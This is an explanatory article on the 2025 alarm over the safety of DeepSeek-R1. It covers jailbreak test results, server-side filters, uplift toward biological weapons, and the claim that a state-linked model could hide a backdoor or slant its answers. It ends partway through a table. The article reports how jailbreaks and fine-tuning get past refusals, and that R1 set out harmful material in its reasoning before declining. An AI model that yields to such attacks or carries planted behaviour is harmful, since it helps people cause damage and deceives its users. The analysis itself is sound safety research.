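# The DeepSeek-R1 safety alarm of 2025 and what followed

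## What DeepSeek-R1 was and what people feared

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. It did about as well in mathematics and programming as OpenAI's o1, its best-known American rival, and anyone could download it for free. Within weeks, researchers, competing developers and several governments warned that R1 lacked safeguards, leaked its users' data to China, repeated state propaganda or might hide deliberate sabotage. These separate claims rest on two largely unrelated arguments, that R1 is dangerous because it will help anybody and that it is dangerous because its maker answers to the Chinese state.

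Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in July 2023. The company belongs to High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang also founded. USASOC, the US Army's special operations command, put the fund's assets at $8 billion. In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, an ordinary chat model with 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, which determine what it writes). R1 is built on the same base model.

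A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek taught R1 to do this largely by trial and error, giving it problems whose answers a computer can check and rewarding each correct attempt. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the company's technical paper, reports that the model scored 79.8% on a 2024 American high-school mathematics competition, against 79.2% for o1.

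When DeepSeek announced R1 in January 2025, it released the code and the model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and sell them as long as they keep the copyright notice. The licence has no list of forbidden uses. DeepSeek also invited people to "distill" R1, which means training a smaller model on R1's answers, and published six such models of its own.

### Three ways to use it

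Most people encountered R1 through DeepSeek's free app or website. Fist testified to Congress that people used the app over 800 million times in March 2025. Software developers could instead pay to connect their own programs to R1 through a programming interface, at $2.19 per million tokens (word fragments) that R1 wrote. The app, website and interface are all hosted services, meaning that the model runs on DeepSeek's own servers.

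The remaining way to use R1 was to download its weights, or trained parameters. Anyone can download, run and alter a model with open weights, beyond the developer's control. The full R1 is too large for a laptop (Meyer, 2025, *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot*), so people who ran "R1" at home were usually running one of the small distilled models, which DeepSeek had made from other companies' open models. Firms with large enough machines could run the full model. Microsoft soon offered it on its own cloud (Stoyanovich, 2025, *Testimony of Dr. Julia Stoyanovich*).

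The fears do not apply equally to the three routes:

| Fear | App or website | Programming interface | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' data reaches China | Yes | Yes | No |
| The model helps with harmful requests | Less, because of a filter | Depends on whether the filter covers it | Yes |
| Answers lean towards Beijing's account | Yes | Yes | Yes, as far as training put the lean there |
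| The model hides planted behaviour | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Nobody can withdraw or repair it | No | No | Yes |

There was never much to dispute in the first row. Under the privacy policy DeepSeek issued on 14 February 2025, the company stores users' information on servers in China and may share it with public authorities. The policy does not cover people who use another company's application built on DeepSeek's interface. That company is supposed to tell them how it handles their data, so a person could in principle send text to DeepSeek in Hangzhou without having heard of the company.

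Running R1's weights offline sends no data to China, but it also bypasses every filter that DeepSeek operates on its servers. The obvious remedy for the privacy problem therefore makes the misuse problem worse. Early advice tended to mention only the privacy benefit. Digiday's *A deep(er) dive into DeepSeek's privacy policies*, for instance, reported that some experts thought R1 could be secure enough for business use on local machines or on American and European servers, and that they saw the bigger risk in DeepSeek's own app, website and interface. That advice is sound for a company worried about its trade secrets, but it doesn't address what a wrongdoer might do with a private copy.

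### Refusals, filters and jailbreaks

A safeguard is anything meant to stop a model from helping with harm. Some safeguards are part of the model's weights and others are added around them, and the difference matters for almost every question about R1's safety.

Refusal training produces the first kind. A language model trained only on internet text will continue any text, including a harmful request, so developers have to train it to decline. DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with answers marked "safe" or "unsafe" and used them to train a separate scoring model. R1 then generated answers and received rewards for those the scoring model rated safe. DeepSeek used these rewards, along with rewards for helpfulness, only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final training stage. Guo and colleagues explain that longer training against a scoring model can raise a model's scores without improving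 its answers.

A model learns to refuse from examples, and what it learns has gaps. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. No developer has closed all the gaps, so the useful comparison between models is how often jailbreaks work on each.

The second kind of safeguard is a server-side filter, which checks prompts or answers on the developer's machines and is not included with downloaded weights. DeepSeek's filter, which Guo and colleagues call a "risk control system", first compares the user's message with a list of keywords. If something matches, it sends the exchange to the older model V3 with written safety standards, and V3 checks whether the answer breaks any of them. The system can then retract the answer. Guo and colleagues place this filter in the "official DeepSeek services" without distinguishing the app from the programming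 interface, which is why the table entry is hedged.

One of the standards requires answers to comply with local policies, laws and regulations, so the system that blocks a recipe for explosives can also censor political content. This is consistent with behavior that users noticed immediately. When Meyer asked the online R1 about Tiananmen Square, it typed out an account of the 1989 massacre, then deleted the text and offered to talk about something else.

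DeepSeek's own tests show that the filter made a large difference. On 1,120 test questions about sensitive or harmful subjects, R1 gave unsafe answers 25.2% of the time without the filter and 8.5% with it. When the testers added jailbreaks, the figures were 85.9% without the filter and 4.3% with it. The company ran these tests itself, with an OpenAI model as the judge, and under jailbreaks the filtered service kept its figure low mainly by rejecting 87.3% of the questions. People who downloaded R1 ran it without the filter. They also did not have these numbers in January, since the safety report that contains them uses comparison scores from April 2025, after the alarm had peaked.

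### The alarm, January to March 2025

The warnings came fast. Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, compiled most of the American events below in February 2025.

- 24 January: the US Navy told its personnel not to use DeepSeek's models in any capacity.
- 27 January: DeepSeek's app stood first in Apple's App Store. The chipmaker Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value that day, according to Stanford FSI's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*.
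- 28 January: the White House confirmed that the National Security Council was reviewing the model, and the Pentagon began to block it on its networks.
- 31 January: the technology company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania published a test in which R1 resisted none of 50 harmful prompts, as Dyos (2025), in *Researchers say they had a '100% attack success rate' on jailbreak attempts*, reported. Texas became the first American state to ban the app from official devices.
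- 5 February: Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, discussed R1 and biological weapons with Schneider (2025), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*.
- 7 February: two members of the House of Representatives introduced a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. One of them, Josh Gottheimer, called it "a five-alarm national security fire".
- Mid-February: South Korea suspended downloads of the app.
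- 13 March: OpenAI urged the US government to consider banning Chinese AI models, as MLex's *OpenAI calls for US to ban AI models produced by China* (2025) recorded.

The Navy acted a week before Cisco's test appeared, citing concerns about the model's "origin and usage". Most of the official measures in those weeks restricted government devices and networks, which makes sense if the worry is where the data goes. These measures could not stop people outside government from using their own copies of the weights.

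### The misuse argument

Spelled out, the first of the two arguments has four premises:

1. R1 refuses little.
2. Its answers give real help to people who want to do harm.
3. Nobody can recall open weights.
4. So people will use R1 to do serious harm.

The argument needs all of them, and in early 2025 the evidence for them was very uneven.

Most of the headlines concerned the first premise. Cisco's result supported it, and so did Amodei's statement that R1 had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" in Anthropic's tests on bioweapons information. But the premise matters less than it seems to for a model with open weights, because anyone who has the weights can train them further. Guo and colleagues concede that such fine-tuning could undo R1's built-in protections, and this would have been true even if DeepSeek had trained R1 to refuse far more. Weak refusals do let people with no technical skill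 and little patience get an answer, as well as those who know how to retrain a model.

The second premise, which concerns uplift, matters most. Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with a model than with the other means available, such as a search engine. A refusal test does not measure uplift, because a model may comply with every harmful request and still give only information found in a library book, or wrong information. There was reason to suspect that R1 might provide more uplift than earlier open models, since reasoning turns scattered facts into a workable plan. Guo and colleagues write in their ethics statement that R1's stronger reasoning makes dangerous plans more feasible to carry out, but they do not measure the effect there. Amodei, whose warning did the most to tie R1 to biological weapons, did not assert the premise for R1, and said in the same conversation with Schneider,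 "I don't think today's models are literally dangerous in this way."

The third premise is close to a matter of fact. DeepSeek could switch off its app, but it cannot delete the copies of the model on other people's computers, and the MIT licence gives it no grounds to object to how they use them. The dispute is over how much this matters. Amodei thought the fuss about open weights was mostly "a red herring" and said that a model's power is what counts, so a weak model is no concern whether or not its maker releases it. On that view, irrevocability only makes an existing danger permanent, so the importance of the third premise depends on the second.

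The fourth claim is a prediction about people. It could be false even if the other three were true, because it also requires that some people want to do serious harm, that a lack of knowledge is what stops them, and that they would choose R1 over the other available models. A fraudster who uses R1 to write better emails is misusing it, but that isn't the kind of harm people meant when they called R1 a national security emergency.

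Some apparent warnings about R1 were really about its successors. Amodei said that models might become dangerous "later this year, perhaps next year", and advised DeepSeek to take safety seriously before then. He was forecasting a trend, and R1 was his evidence that a Chinese company was now part of it and careless about safeguards. The forecast could turn out right even if R1 never hurt anybody, and an attack carried out with a later model would not show that R1 had been dangerous. Similarly, *Security Stress Test*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, found the safeguards of the much later DeepSeek-V4-Pro just as easy to get past, but that is evidence about V4-Pro and the company's habits rather than about R1.

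### The disloyalty argument

The other argument is about the developer. DeepSeek is subject to Chinese law and cannot refuse the Chinese state's demands, so its products may serve the state against their own users. OpenAI put this most bluntly in its March letter to the White House, which compared DeepSeek to the telecommunications company Huawei. In a passage reproduced in TechRadar's *OpenAI calls on US government to ban DeepSeek*, the letter warned that DeepSeek "could be compelled" by the Chinese Communist Party to tamper with its models and make them do damage. Anthropic also raised R1 in its submission, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic raise alarm over China's Deepseek*.

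Disloyalty could take three forms, some more speculative than others. One was that DeepSeek might collect data on its users for the Chinese state. DeepSeek stated in its privacy policy that it collected user data and kept it in China. Gottheimer made the further claim that there was "deeply disturbing evidence" that the state was exploiting the data.

People also feared that DeepSeek might spread propaganda through slant, a systematic lean in a model's answers towards one political account of events, including refusals and omissions. Anyone with the app could quickly see some of this, but it was less clear how much was in the model's weights. Meyer's small local copy answered questions about Tiananmen, while Human Rights in China's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line* relayed a user's report of a local copy that recited official lines.

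DeepSeek might also have planted a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that a developer deliberately puts into a model and that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears. This is the risk that would remain even if the model ran on an offline machine. It is also the one OpenAI supported least in its letter, writing only that it "could" happen. OpenAI inferred this possibility from DeepSeek's legal position, and the same inference would apply equally to any model from any Chinese firm. OpenAI was also asking the government to consider shutting out a competitor, which doesn't make the inference wrong but is a reason to want evidence from somebody else.

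The two arguments are slightly in tension. The misuse argument is that DeepSeek has too little control over what R1 does, while the disloyalty argument is that it has too much. A person can consistently hold both, since a model might be lax about explosives and strict about Tiananmen. But fixing one problem seldom fixes the other, and evidence for one argument doesn't support the other. The Cisco result, for example, doesn't show whether R1 is loyal to its users.

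### Sceptics at the time

Not everyone shared the alarm. On 21 February, a contributor from South Korea argued in the Internet Governance Project's *The Frontier Illusion* (2025) that countries leading in a technology tend to overestimate how fast latecomers are catching up, and then mistake them for equals. The contributor saw R1's weak safeguards as a sign of immaturity, comparing DeepSeek to new carmakers, which compete first on price, horsepower and design and take longer to become reliable and safe. On this view, DeepSeek, with its small and junior staff, had skimped on safety and reliability in the same way.

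This partly answers the disloyalty argument, because haste explains missing safeguards at least as well as malice does. It answers the misuse argument less well, because a model without safeguards can be misused whatever the reason they are missing, and the Internet Governance Project essay itself relies on Cisco's result to show how immature R1 was. The essay also cites a test in which R1 made things up 14.3% of the time, against 3.9% for V3. Although the essay doesn't draw this conclusion, that is a reason to doubt the second premise, since a model that invents facts is a poor guide to anything difficult and dangerous. On privacy, the essay sided with the regulators. It treated DeepSeek's failure to meet ordinary data protection law in South Korea as legitimate grounds for scrutiny, apart from any rivalry with China.

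The French institute Ifri (2025) was more cynical. It compared the reaction to R1 with the earlier shock over Huawei's phones with advanced Chinese chips, and described a recurring American "media frenzy" in which Washington singles out an adversary to spur its own technology sector. This may well explain why Washington was so receptive to the warnings, but it doesn't show whether they were true.

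## Did R1 refuse harmful requests?

R1 refused many harmful requests when people asked directly, but it rarely resisted jailbreaks. So the first premise of the misuse argument, that R1 refuses little, is about half right. Tests from early 2025 show that R1 was much easier to jailbreak than the best American models, but not that it was easier to jailbreak than other open-weight models.

### What a jailbreak test measures

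In a jailbreak test, researchers apply an attack to each harmful request on a list, send the result to the model, and have a judge (usually another language model) decide whether the answer complies. The attack success rate is the share of requests that got a compliant answer. It depends on the attack as much as on the model, so a model that scores 60% in one study may be safer than one that scores 40% in another.

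A model may refuse plain harmful requests but comply with jailbreaks, and even then its answers may be useless to a criminal.

A model can be counted as complying with harmful requests far more often than it provides harmful content. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) reports that an automated attack succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-4o in 60.9% of attempts and against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in 40%. Counting only answers with real harmful content lowered the rates to 45.8% for GPT-4o and zero for Claude. The Claude answers originally counted as successful attacks were harmless reinterpretations of the request, educational text with caveats, or refusals in which Claude identified the jailbreak.

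Most tests of R1 stopped at compliance, so they are only weak evidence about uplift.

### Fifty requests from HarmBench

Researchers at Robust Intelligence, a security firm Cisco had bought the year before, worked with the University of Pennsylvania to run the test behind the January headlines. Cisco published the results on its blog. The researchers took their requests from HarmBench, a public collection that *HarmBench* (2024) introduced as a common standard for comparing attacks and models.

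HarmBench has 510 harmful "behaviors", 400 of them text-only. Its creators left out requests that are harmful only in some settings, according to *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025). This exclusion makes answers easier to score. The requests still vary widely in seriousness. The seven categories listed in SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* include chemical weapons and copyright violations, and reciting a copyrighted text counts as a failure just as explaining how to make a poison does. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek links its model's low HarmBench score to questions about intellectual property.

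Cisco drew 50 of the 400 text requests at random, covering six of the seven categories. It then used an automated attack to search for a jailbreak for each request. Software detected refusals, and people checked the jailbreaks. The researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choices, to zero. Cisco calls this the most conservative setting, but it mainly helps because the model tends to give the same answer each time. The whole assessment cost less than $50.

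The attack worked on R1 for all 50 requests. Cisco charted the other models' scores as percentages, and the counts, intervals and p-values below are calculated from those percentages and the sample size of 50.

| Model | Developer | Requests jailbroken | Attack success rate | 95% interval | p-value against R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 50 of 50 | 100% | 93–100% | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 48 of 50 | 96% | 86–99.5% | 0.49 |
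| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 43 of 50 | 86% | 73–94% | 0.012 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | 32 of 50 | 64% | 49–77% | below 0.001 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 18 of 50 | 36% | 23–51% | below 0.001 |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 13 of 50 | 26% | 15–40% | below 0.001 |

The attack succeeded on all 50 requests tested, but its true success rate could be lower than 100%. An attack that works on 93% of such requests would still succeed on all 50 in roughly one test out of 40, which is why the interval starts near 93%. Even at that rate, R1's refusals gave almost no protection against this attack.

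The p-values come from Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a difference at least this large if two models were in fact equally easy to jailbreak. Against Llama the sum is simple. The two models blocked two requests between them out of 100, and Llama blocked both. If each block were equally likely to fall to either model, both would fall to the same one about half the time. So the difference between 100% and 96% could easily be luck. (Treating the results as pairs, on the assumption that every model got the same 50 requests, gives 0.5.)

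The difference between R1 and GPT-4o is borderline. Its p-value of 0.012 would usually count as statistically significant, but Cisco compared R1 with five models, and a cautious correction for five comparisons lowers the threshold to 0.01. The gap between R1 and o1-preview is much clearer, since chance alone would produce one that large less than one time in a trillion.

With only 50 requests, a rival would have had to block at least six to be confidently called safer than R1. The test could separate good models from bad ones, but it was too small to rank the bad ones. SecurityWeek was correct that R1 was the only model with a 100% attack success rate, but that means very little when the next model was at 96%. Some reporters noticed this at the time. Tangermann wrote in *DeepSeek Failed Every Single Security Test, Researchers Found* that Llama 3.1 "flunked almost as badly".

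Llama 3.1 405B, from an American developer, also had open weights. The two open models in the test did worse than the four closed ones, which fits the idea that openness or weak refusal training explains the result better than nationality does. Two open models are too few to establish that either.

Cisco had a commercial interest in the subject. Its post mentions its own product, AI Defense, and advises businesses to use third-party guardrails. That is no reason to doubt the count, but it may help explain why the post focuses on R1 and hardly mentions Llama. The post also doesn't specify whether the researchers used DeepSeek's hosted service or ran the model's weights directly. The difference matters because DeepSeek's own figures show its server-side filter stopping most jailbreaks.

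Jailbreak resistance matters less when someone has the model's weights and can retrain it. On 3 February 2025, three days after Cisco's post, *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025) called R1's guardrails "illusory and easily removed". It applied the same words to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, closed models whose developers let customers fine-tune them. Cisco's ranking covers only attacks by users who can prompt a model but not retrain it. Murphy and colleagues found that all four models had the same weakness once users could retrain them.

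### What happened when people just asked

Several academic groups tested R1 without jailbreaks. The share of unsafe answers they found ranged from 12% to 48%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what they tested and what they counted.

The lowest rate of unsafe answers for R1 comes from a Spanish study, *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues, 2025). It tested R1 and o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model that OpenAI was about to release, on the same 1,260 unsafe requests. The requests covered 14 subjects, from animal abuse to terrorism, in a range of writing styles. R1 gave 151 unsafe answers (12.0%), about ten times as many as o3-mini, which gave 15 (1.2%).

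But that test used the distilled 70-billion-parameter version of R1, which is built on Meta's Llama, because the full model was too big for the researchers' computer. And OpenAI's filter rejected 565 of the requests, or 44.8%, apparently before o3-mini received them. Arrieta and colleagues acknowledge that they were testing OpenAI's whole system against a bare model.

The group's earlier tests offer a fairer comparison, because they used the same requests on older OpenAI models that had no such filter. The automatic judge flagged 79 of GPT-4o's answers as unsafe and 59 of GPT-4's. It flagged 161 of the distilled R1's, before people checked them. By that count, the distilled R1 gave about twice as many unsafe answers as GPT-4o, not ten times as many. All these counts may be too low, since people rechecked only the answers that the judge had marked as unsafe or doubtful.

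Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, tested the full R1 on AIR-Bench, a much larger set of 5,694 requests covering 314 kinds of risk drawn from eight government regulations and sixteen company policies. An answer counted as safe only if it contained nothing that helped with the request. R1 was safe 51.6% of the time, against 70.1% for o3-mini, 52.9% for Meta's Llama 3.3 and 38.8% for DeepSeek's own V3. Even with this many requests, the gap between R1 and Llama could be due to chance. The strict standard explains why every model scored badly, including o3-mini.

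R1 did far worse on cybercrime, where it rarely refused even without jailbreaks. When Zhou and colleagues made 377 requests for help with cyberattacks, R1 responded safely to 7.4% of them, V3 to 14.6%, Llama 3.3 to 27.1% and o3-mini to 80.9%. They also ran 200 simulated conversations in which they told a model to trick someone into giving up secrets or running malicious software. R1 and V3 complied every time, Llama 96% of the time and o3-mini 5% of the time.

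Zhou and colleagues also tried jailbreaks from a set of 810 prompts. The jailbreaks succeeded against R1 73.9% of the time, a high rate, but lower than the rates for Llama 3.3 (82.1%) and V3 (84.6%). R1 was thus the hardest of the open models to jailbreak in this test, while the rate for o3-mini was 56.6%. Cisco's January test had used different attacks and found a higher rate for R1. Hostility towards that test is unlikely to explain the milder result, since two of the researchers worked at Cisco, which also paid for part of the project.

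### Refusals in Chinese

*Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of R1 in Chinese by China Unicom, a state-owned telecommunications company. The tests used a benchmark that follows a Chinese government standard for AI services, with about 460 risky questions, judging by the reported percentages. R1 refused 67.6% of them and V3 refused 59.8%, while the best model, Alibaba's Qwen1.5-32B, refused 77.7%.

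R1's refusal rate varied widely by category. It refused only 32.0% of questions that invited discrimination but 94.0% of those under "violation of values", the highest score of any model in the test. The benchmark's definition of safety is partly political. In one multiple-choice question, the answer scored as correct is that posting evidence that a disputed reef belongs to the Philippines amounts to inciting secession. A high refusal rate on such a test is partly a measure of censorship, so the 67.6% does not measure the same thing as the American figures.

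Zhang and colleagues also recorded a harm rate, the share of answers they judged harmful. For R1 it was zero, even though the model failed to refuse a third of the questions. Their measure seems lenient, because the same paper reproduces an R1 answer that offers ways to bring about age discrimination. Still, the result suggests that harmful answers can be much rarer than failures to refuse.

*Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) reports that attack success rates for DeepSeek's models differed by 21.7% on average between Chinese and English, so test results in one language are an unreliable guide to results in the other.

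Two other papers add a little more evidence. *OpenThoughts* (2025), a study of how to train reasoning models, includes a HarmBench score for the distilled 7-billion-parameter R1. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) covers R1-0528, DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1. The table gives the failure rate in each test without jailbreaks. A failure is an unsafe answer or, for China Unicom, a question that the model did not refuse.

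| Test | Requests | Version of R1 | R1's failure rate | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrieta and colleagues | 1,260 | Distilled, 70B | 12.0% | o3-mini with filter 1.2% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 5,694 | Full | 48.4% | V3 61.2%, Llama 3.3 47.1%, o3-mini 29.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues | about 460, in Chinese | Full | 32.4% | V3 40.2%, Qwen1.5-32B 22.3% |
| *OpenThoughts* | 400 | Distilled, 7B | 30.5% | – |
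| *FlagEval Findings Report* | 120 | R1-0528 | 30.0% | V3 (March 2025) 30.8%, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus 7.5% |

R1 is worse than the best model in every row that has a comparison. It is never clearly worse than its predecessor V3.

### How bad were the answers?

For requests that both R1 and V3 had answered unsafely, Zhou and colleagues also had automatic graders score how helpful each answer was to the person asking. R1's answers generally scored higher, because they were more detailed and better organised. In the simulated phishing conversations, another model rated R1's skill at manipulation 2.89 out of 5, against 2.17 for V3 and 1.61 for Llama 3.3. Arrieta and colleagues had a similar impression from reading the answers themselves, and noted that the distilled R1 often gave excessive detail.

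This is the best evidence in these studies that R1's failures were worse than other models' failures, and it makes sense that a more capable model would write more competent harmful answers. But an automatic grader that rewards detail and structure is not a reliable test of whether a procedure would work. It would probably give a high score to a confident, well-organised answer even if an error in it would make the procedure fail.

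R1 also shows its reasoning, so scoring only its final answers makes it look somewhat safer than it was. Zhou and colleagues found that R1 usually decided whether to refuse while it was reasoning, and sometimes set out harmful material before deciding. In one case it listed ways to break into a network, noted that this was illegal, and then declined. On AIR-Bench, the reasoning was safe 48.5% of the time and the final answers 51.6%. In a test of unsafe computer code, the figures were 38.9% and 49.6%.

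### Did cheap training weaken R1?

To explain its result, Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods, including reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), chain-of-thought self-evaluation and distillation, "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". News reports repeated this explanation, which is appealing because it implies that DeepSeek's low costs had a hidden downside.

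Cisco's test couldn't isolate the effect of DeepSeek's training method. That would require comparing two versions of a model that had the same safety training and differed only in that method. Cisco tested one DeepSeek model and five models from other companies, which differed from it in almost every way.

Cisco's own scores count against the explanation. The most resistant model, o1-preview, also reasons through a chain of thought. Llama 3.1 405B, which did about as badly as R1, isn't a reasoning model and came from one of the richest technology companies in the world. Distillation is also an unlikely cause, because DeepSeek used it to make small models from R1, not to make R1 itself.

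Comparing R1 with V3 is more informative because they share a base model. If reasoning training weakened the safeguards, R1 should be consistently less safe. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* found R1's average attack success rate 30.4% higher than V3's, and *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a long study of R1's reasoning, also found R1 less safe. But Zhou and colleagues found R1 safer than V3 on AIR-Bench and under jailbreaks, and less safe on cyberattacks. In China Unicom's test, R1 refused more risky questions than V3 but was worse at recognising risky content in multiple-choice questions, getting about 71% right compared with V3's 84%. Which model appears safer depends on the test, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that reasoning training simply weakened the safeguards.

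The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that fine-tuning a model on reasoning problems without safety examples can undo some of its earlier refusal training. *OpenThoughts* reports this for models built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Zhou and colleagues saw the same in the distilled 70-billion-parameter R1, which was less safe than Llama 3.3 on all four of their tests with plain requests, though slightly harder to jailbreak. People who ran a distilled R1 at home may well have had a model with weaker refusals than the one DeepSeek started from.

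Further training could repair R1's weak refusals. China Unicom later gave the R1 models extra safety training, and *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) reports large gains in safety without a notable loss of reasoning ability. *RealSafe-R1* (2025) reports the same for another set of retrained versions. These results suggest that R1's reasoning ability did not depend on its weak refusals.

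Reasoning can help a model refuse. In Cisco's 2026 test of 15 closed models, attacks over long conversations succeeded almost 45 percentage points less often against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast when its reasoning mode was on. In the FlagEval test, jailbreaks worked only 2.1% of the time on Phi-4-reasoning-plus, an open reasoning model from Microsoft.

DeepSeek most likely put little effort into safety, as its late and brief use of safety rewards suggests. A reader commenting under Cisco's post made much the same point, objecting that "compromised" suggested a side effect of the method. None of these studies proves this explanation or Cisco's, but this one fits the results better, including Llama's.

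### Later Chinese models

DeepSeek's next models resisted jailbreaks better, at least in the FlagEval test. The attack success rate was 66.7% for the March 2025 version of V3 and 39.6% for R1-0528. For V3.1, a later model that can answer with or without reasoning, it was 34.4% without reasoning and 25.0% with it. On plain requests, all four scores were between 26.7% and 30.8%, a difference too small to be meaningful with 120 requests.

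Later in 2025, the US government tested R1-0528 with a different jailbreak and measured a rate of 94%, against 8% for American models, so 39.6% can't safely be treated as R1-0528's true rate.

Cisco ran further tests in late 2025 on eight open models, three of them Chinese (DeepSeek V3.1, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air). VentureBeat reported that single-message attacks succeeded about 13% of the time on average. When attackers could continue the conversation, the lowest success rate was 25.86%, for a small Google model, according to Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco*. The highest was 92.78%, for Mistral Large-2, a French model.

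Closed models had the same problem. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in Cisco's follow-up, Google's Gemini 3 Pro went from 18.1% under single messages to 73.4% in longer conversations, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 went from 2.7% to 24.7%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did better, at 11.16% in longer conversations. The best closed models were still well ahead, but some closed models did worse than some open ones, so "open" and "Chinese" had become poor predictors of how a model would do.

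DeepSeek made more progress on refusing plain harmful requests than on resisting jailbreaks. *Security Stress Test* reported that by May 2026, DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every plainly harmful request FAR.AI put to it, but its safeguards failed almost completely under attack.

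## Did R1 give useful help towards biological weapons?

R1 probably gave very little useful help towards biological weapons, although no published experiment seems to have tested this directly. According to Anthropic, R1 freely answered questions about biological weapons, which is plausible given other tests of its safeguards. But an answer only helps attackers if it lets them do something they could not have done otherwise, and the largest laboratory trial so far found no significant benefit to beginners even from stronger models. The open Chinese models of 2026 are harder to judge. They outscore human experts on written tests about laboratory work with dangerous viruses, but it is unclear how much that would help someone doing the work.

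### What Amodei said

In a February 2025 interview for ChinaTalk, Schneider asked Amodei whether he had anything to say to DeepSeek. Amodei complimented its engineers, then discussed Anthropic's tests of whether a model will supply facts about bioweapons that a person would struggle to find through Google or in a textbook. He said DeepSeek's model "did the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested" because it had "absolutely no blocks" against doing so.

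Amodei's stated reason for saying that R1 "did the worst" was that it lacked blocks on the obscure information being tested. He did not say how many of its answers were correct, or whether it knew more than Anthropic's own models, so the result does not show that R1 knew more dangerous facts than any other model. Adler (2025), in *Are We Ready for a ‘DeepSeek for Bioweapons’?*, also took the finding to be about missing guardrails, and added that the model was "not yet highly capable in this domain". That fits Amodei's qualification that the danger lay with later models.

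Amodei didn't give the questions, the scores or the names of the comparison models, and Anthropic didn't publish them. He also didn't specify which DeepSeek model he meant, though Adler understood it to be R1. Anthropic had a good reason to keep the questions secret, since a list of hard-to-find facts about bioweapons would be hazardous, but that reason doesn't apply to the number of questions, the refusal rates or the names of the other models. Without the names, outsiders can't tell whether "basically any model" included other open models, such as the Llama model that did almost as badly as R1 in Cisco's test.

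The claim that R1 had "absolutely no blocks" also goes further than the academic tests, in which R1 refused many plainly harmful requests. Both could be true if R1's refusal training didn't cover the kind of question Anthropic asked, since a technical question about an obscure laboratory detail need not look harmful.

Anthropic competes with DeepSeek. In the same interview, Amodei said that DeepSeek was perhaps joining the handful of companies able to train the best models, and he urged the US government to stop sales to China of the H20, an Nvidia chip that was still legal to export. Evidence that DeepSeek was careless about bioweapons helped his case. These interests are reasons to want the data behind his claim, but they don't show that it was false. Amodei also said that R1 wasn't dangerous yet, which he is unlikely to have said if he were trying to frighten people about it.

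### Answering, knowing and doing

To measure uplift, researchers let one group of people use a model and give another group only ordinary resources such as a search engine, then count how many people in each group succeed at a task. The risk ratio is the success rate with the model divided by the success rate without it. A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference, and a ratio of 2 means it doubled the success rate.

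Such trials are slow and expensive, so most biological-risk tests are either refusal tests, which count how often a model answers, or knowledge tests, which check whether the answers are right. Knowledge tests usually use questions experts have written about practical laboratory problems. Amodei's statement was about whether R1 would answer. By itself, it provides little evidence of whether the answers were right, and even less of what a person could do with them.

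An answer gives no uplift if it is wrong or available in any library, and a beginner would struggle to spot the mistakes. Using a correct answer that is hard to find elsewhere may still take skills the reader doesn't have, such as keeping cells free of contamination or noticing when they are unhealthy. Even a skilled person still has to get the materials and equipment. R1 could have been no help with any of this and still have scored as the least restricted model Anthropic had ever tested.

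DeepSeek had not reported an uplift trial by July 2025, but neither had most of its rivals. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven developers, listed one only for Anthropic. In that trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other could also use a version of Claude without its safeguards. The trial did test uplift, but only in writing plans, since nobody had to carry one out.

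### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested practical laboratory skills in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks' experience of the main techniques. From late June to late August 2025, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory. They worked alone, without a teacher, on five tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial was a harmless one that biologists use to carry genes into cells.

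The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to a group that could use the internet and any of the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to a group that had the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone had first taken a four-hour course in using chatbots. The chatbots ran without safety classifiers, the separate programs developers use to block dangerous exchanges. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from. Hong and colleagues' main measure, registered in advance, was how many people completed all three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus).

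| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Risk ratio | p-value |
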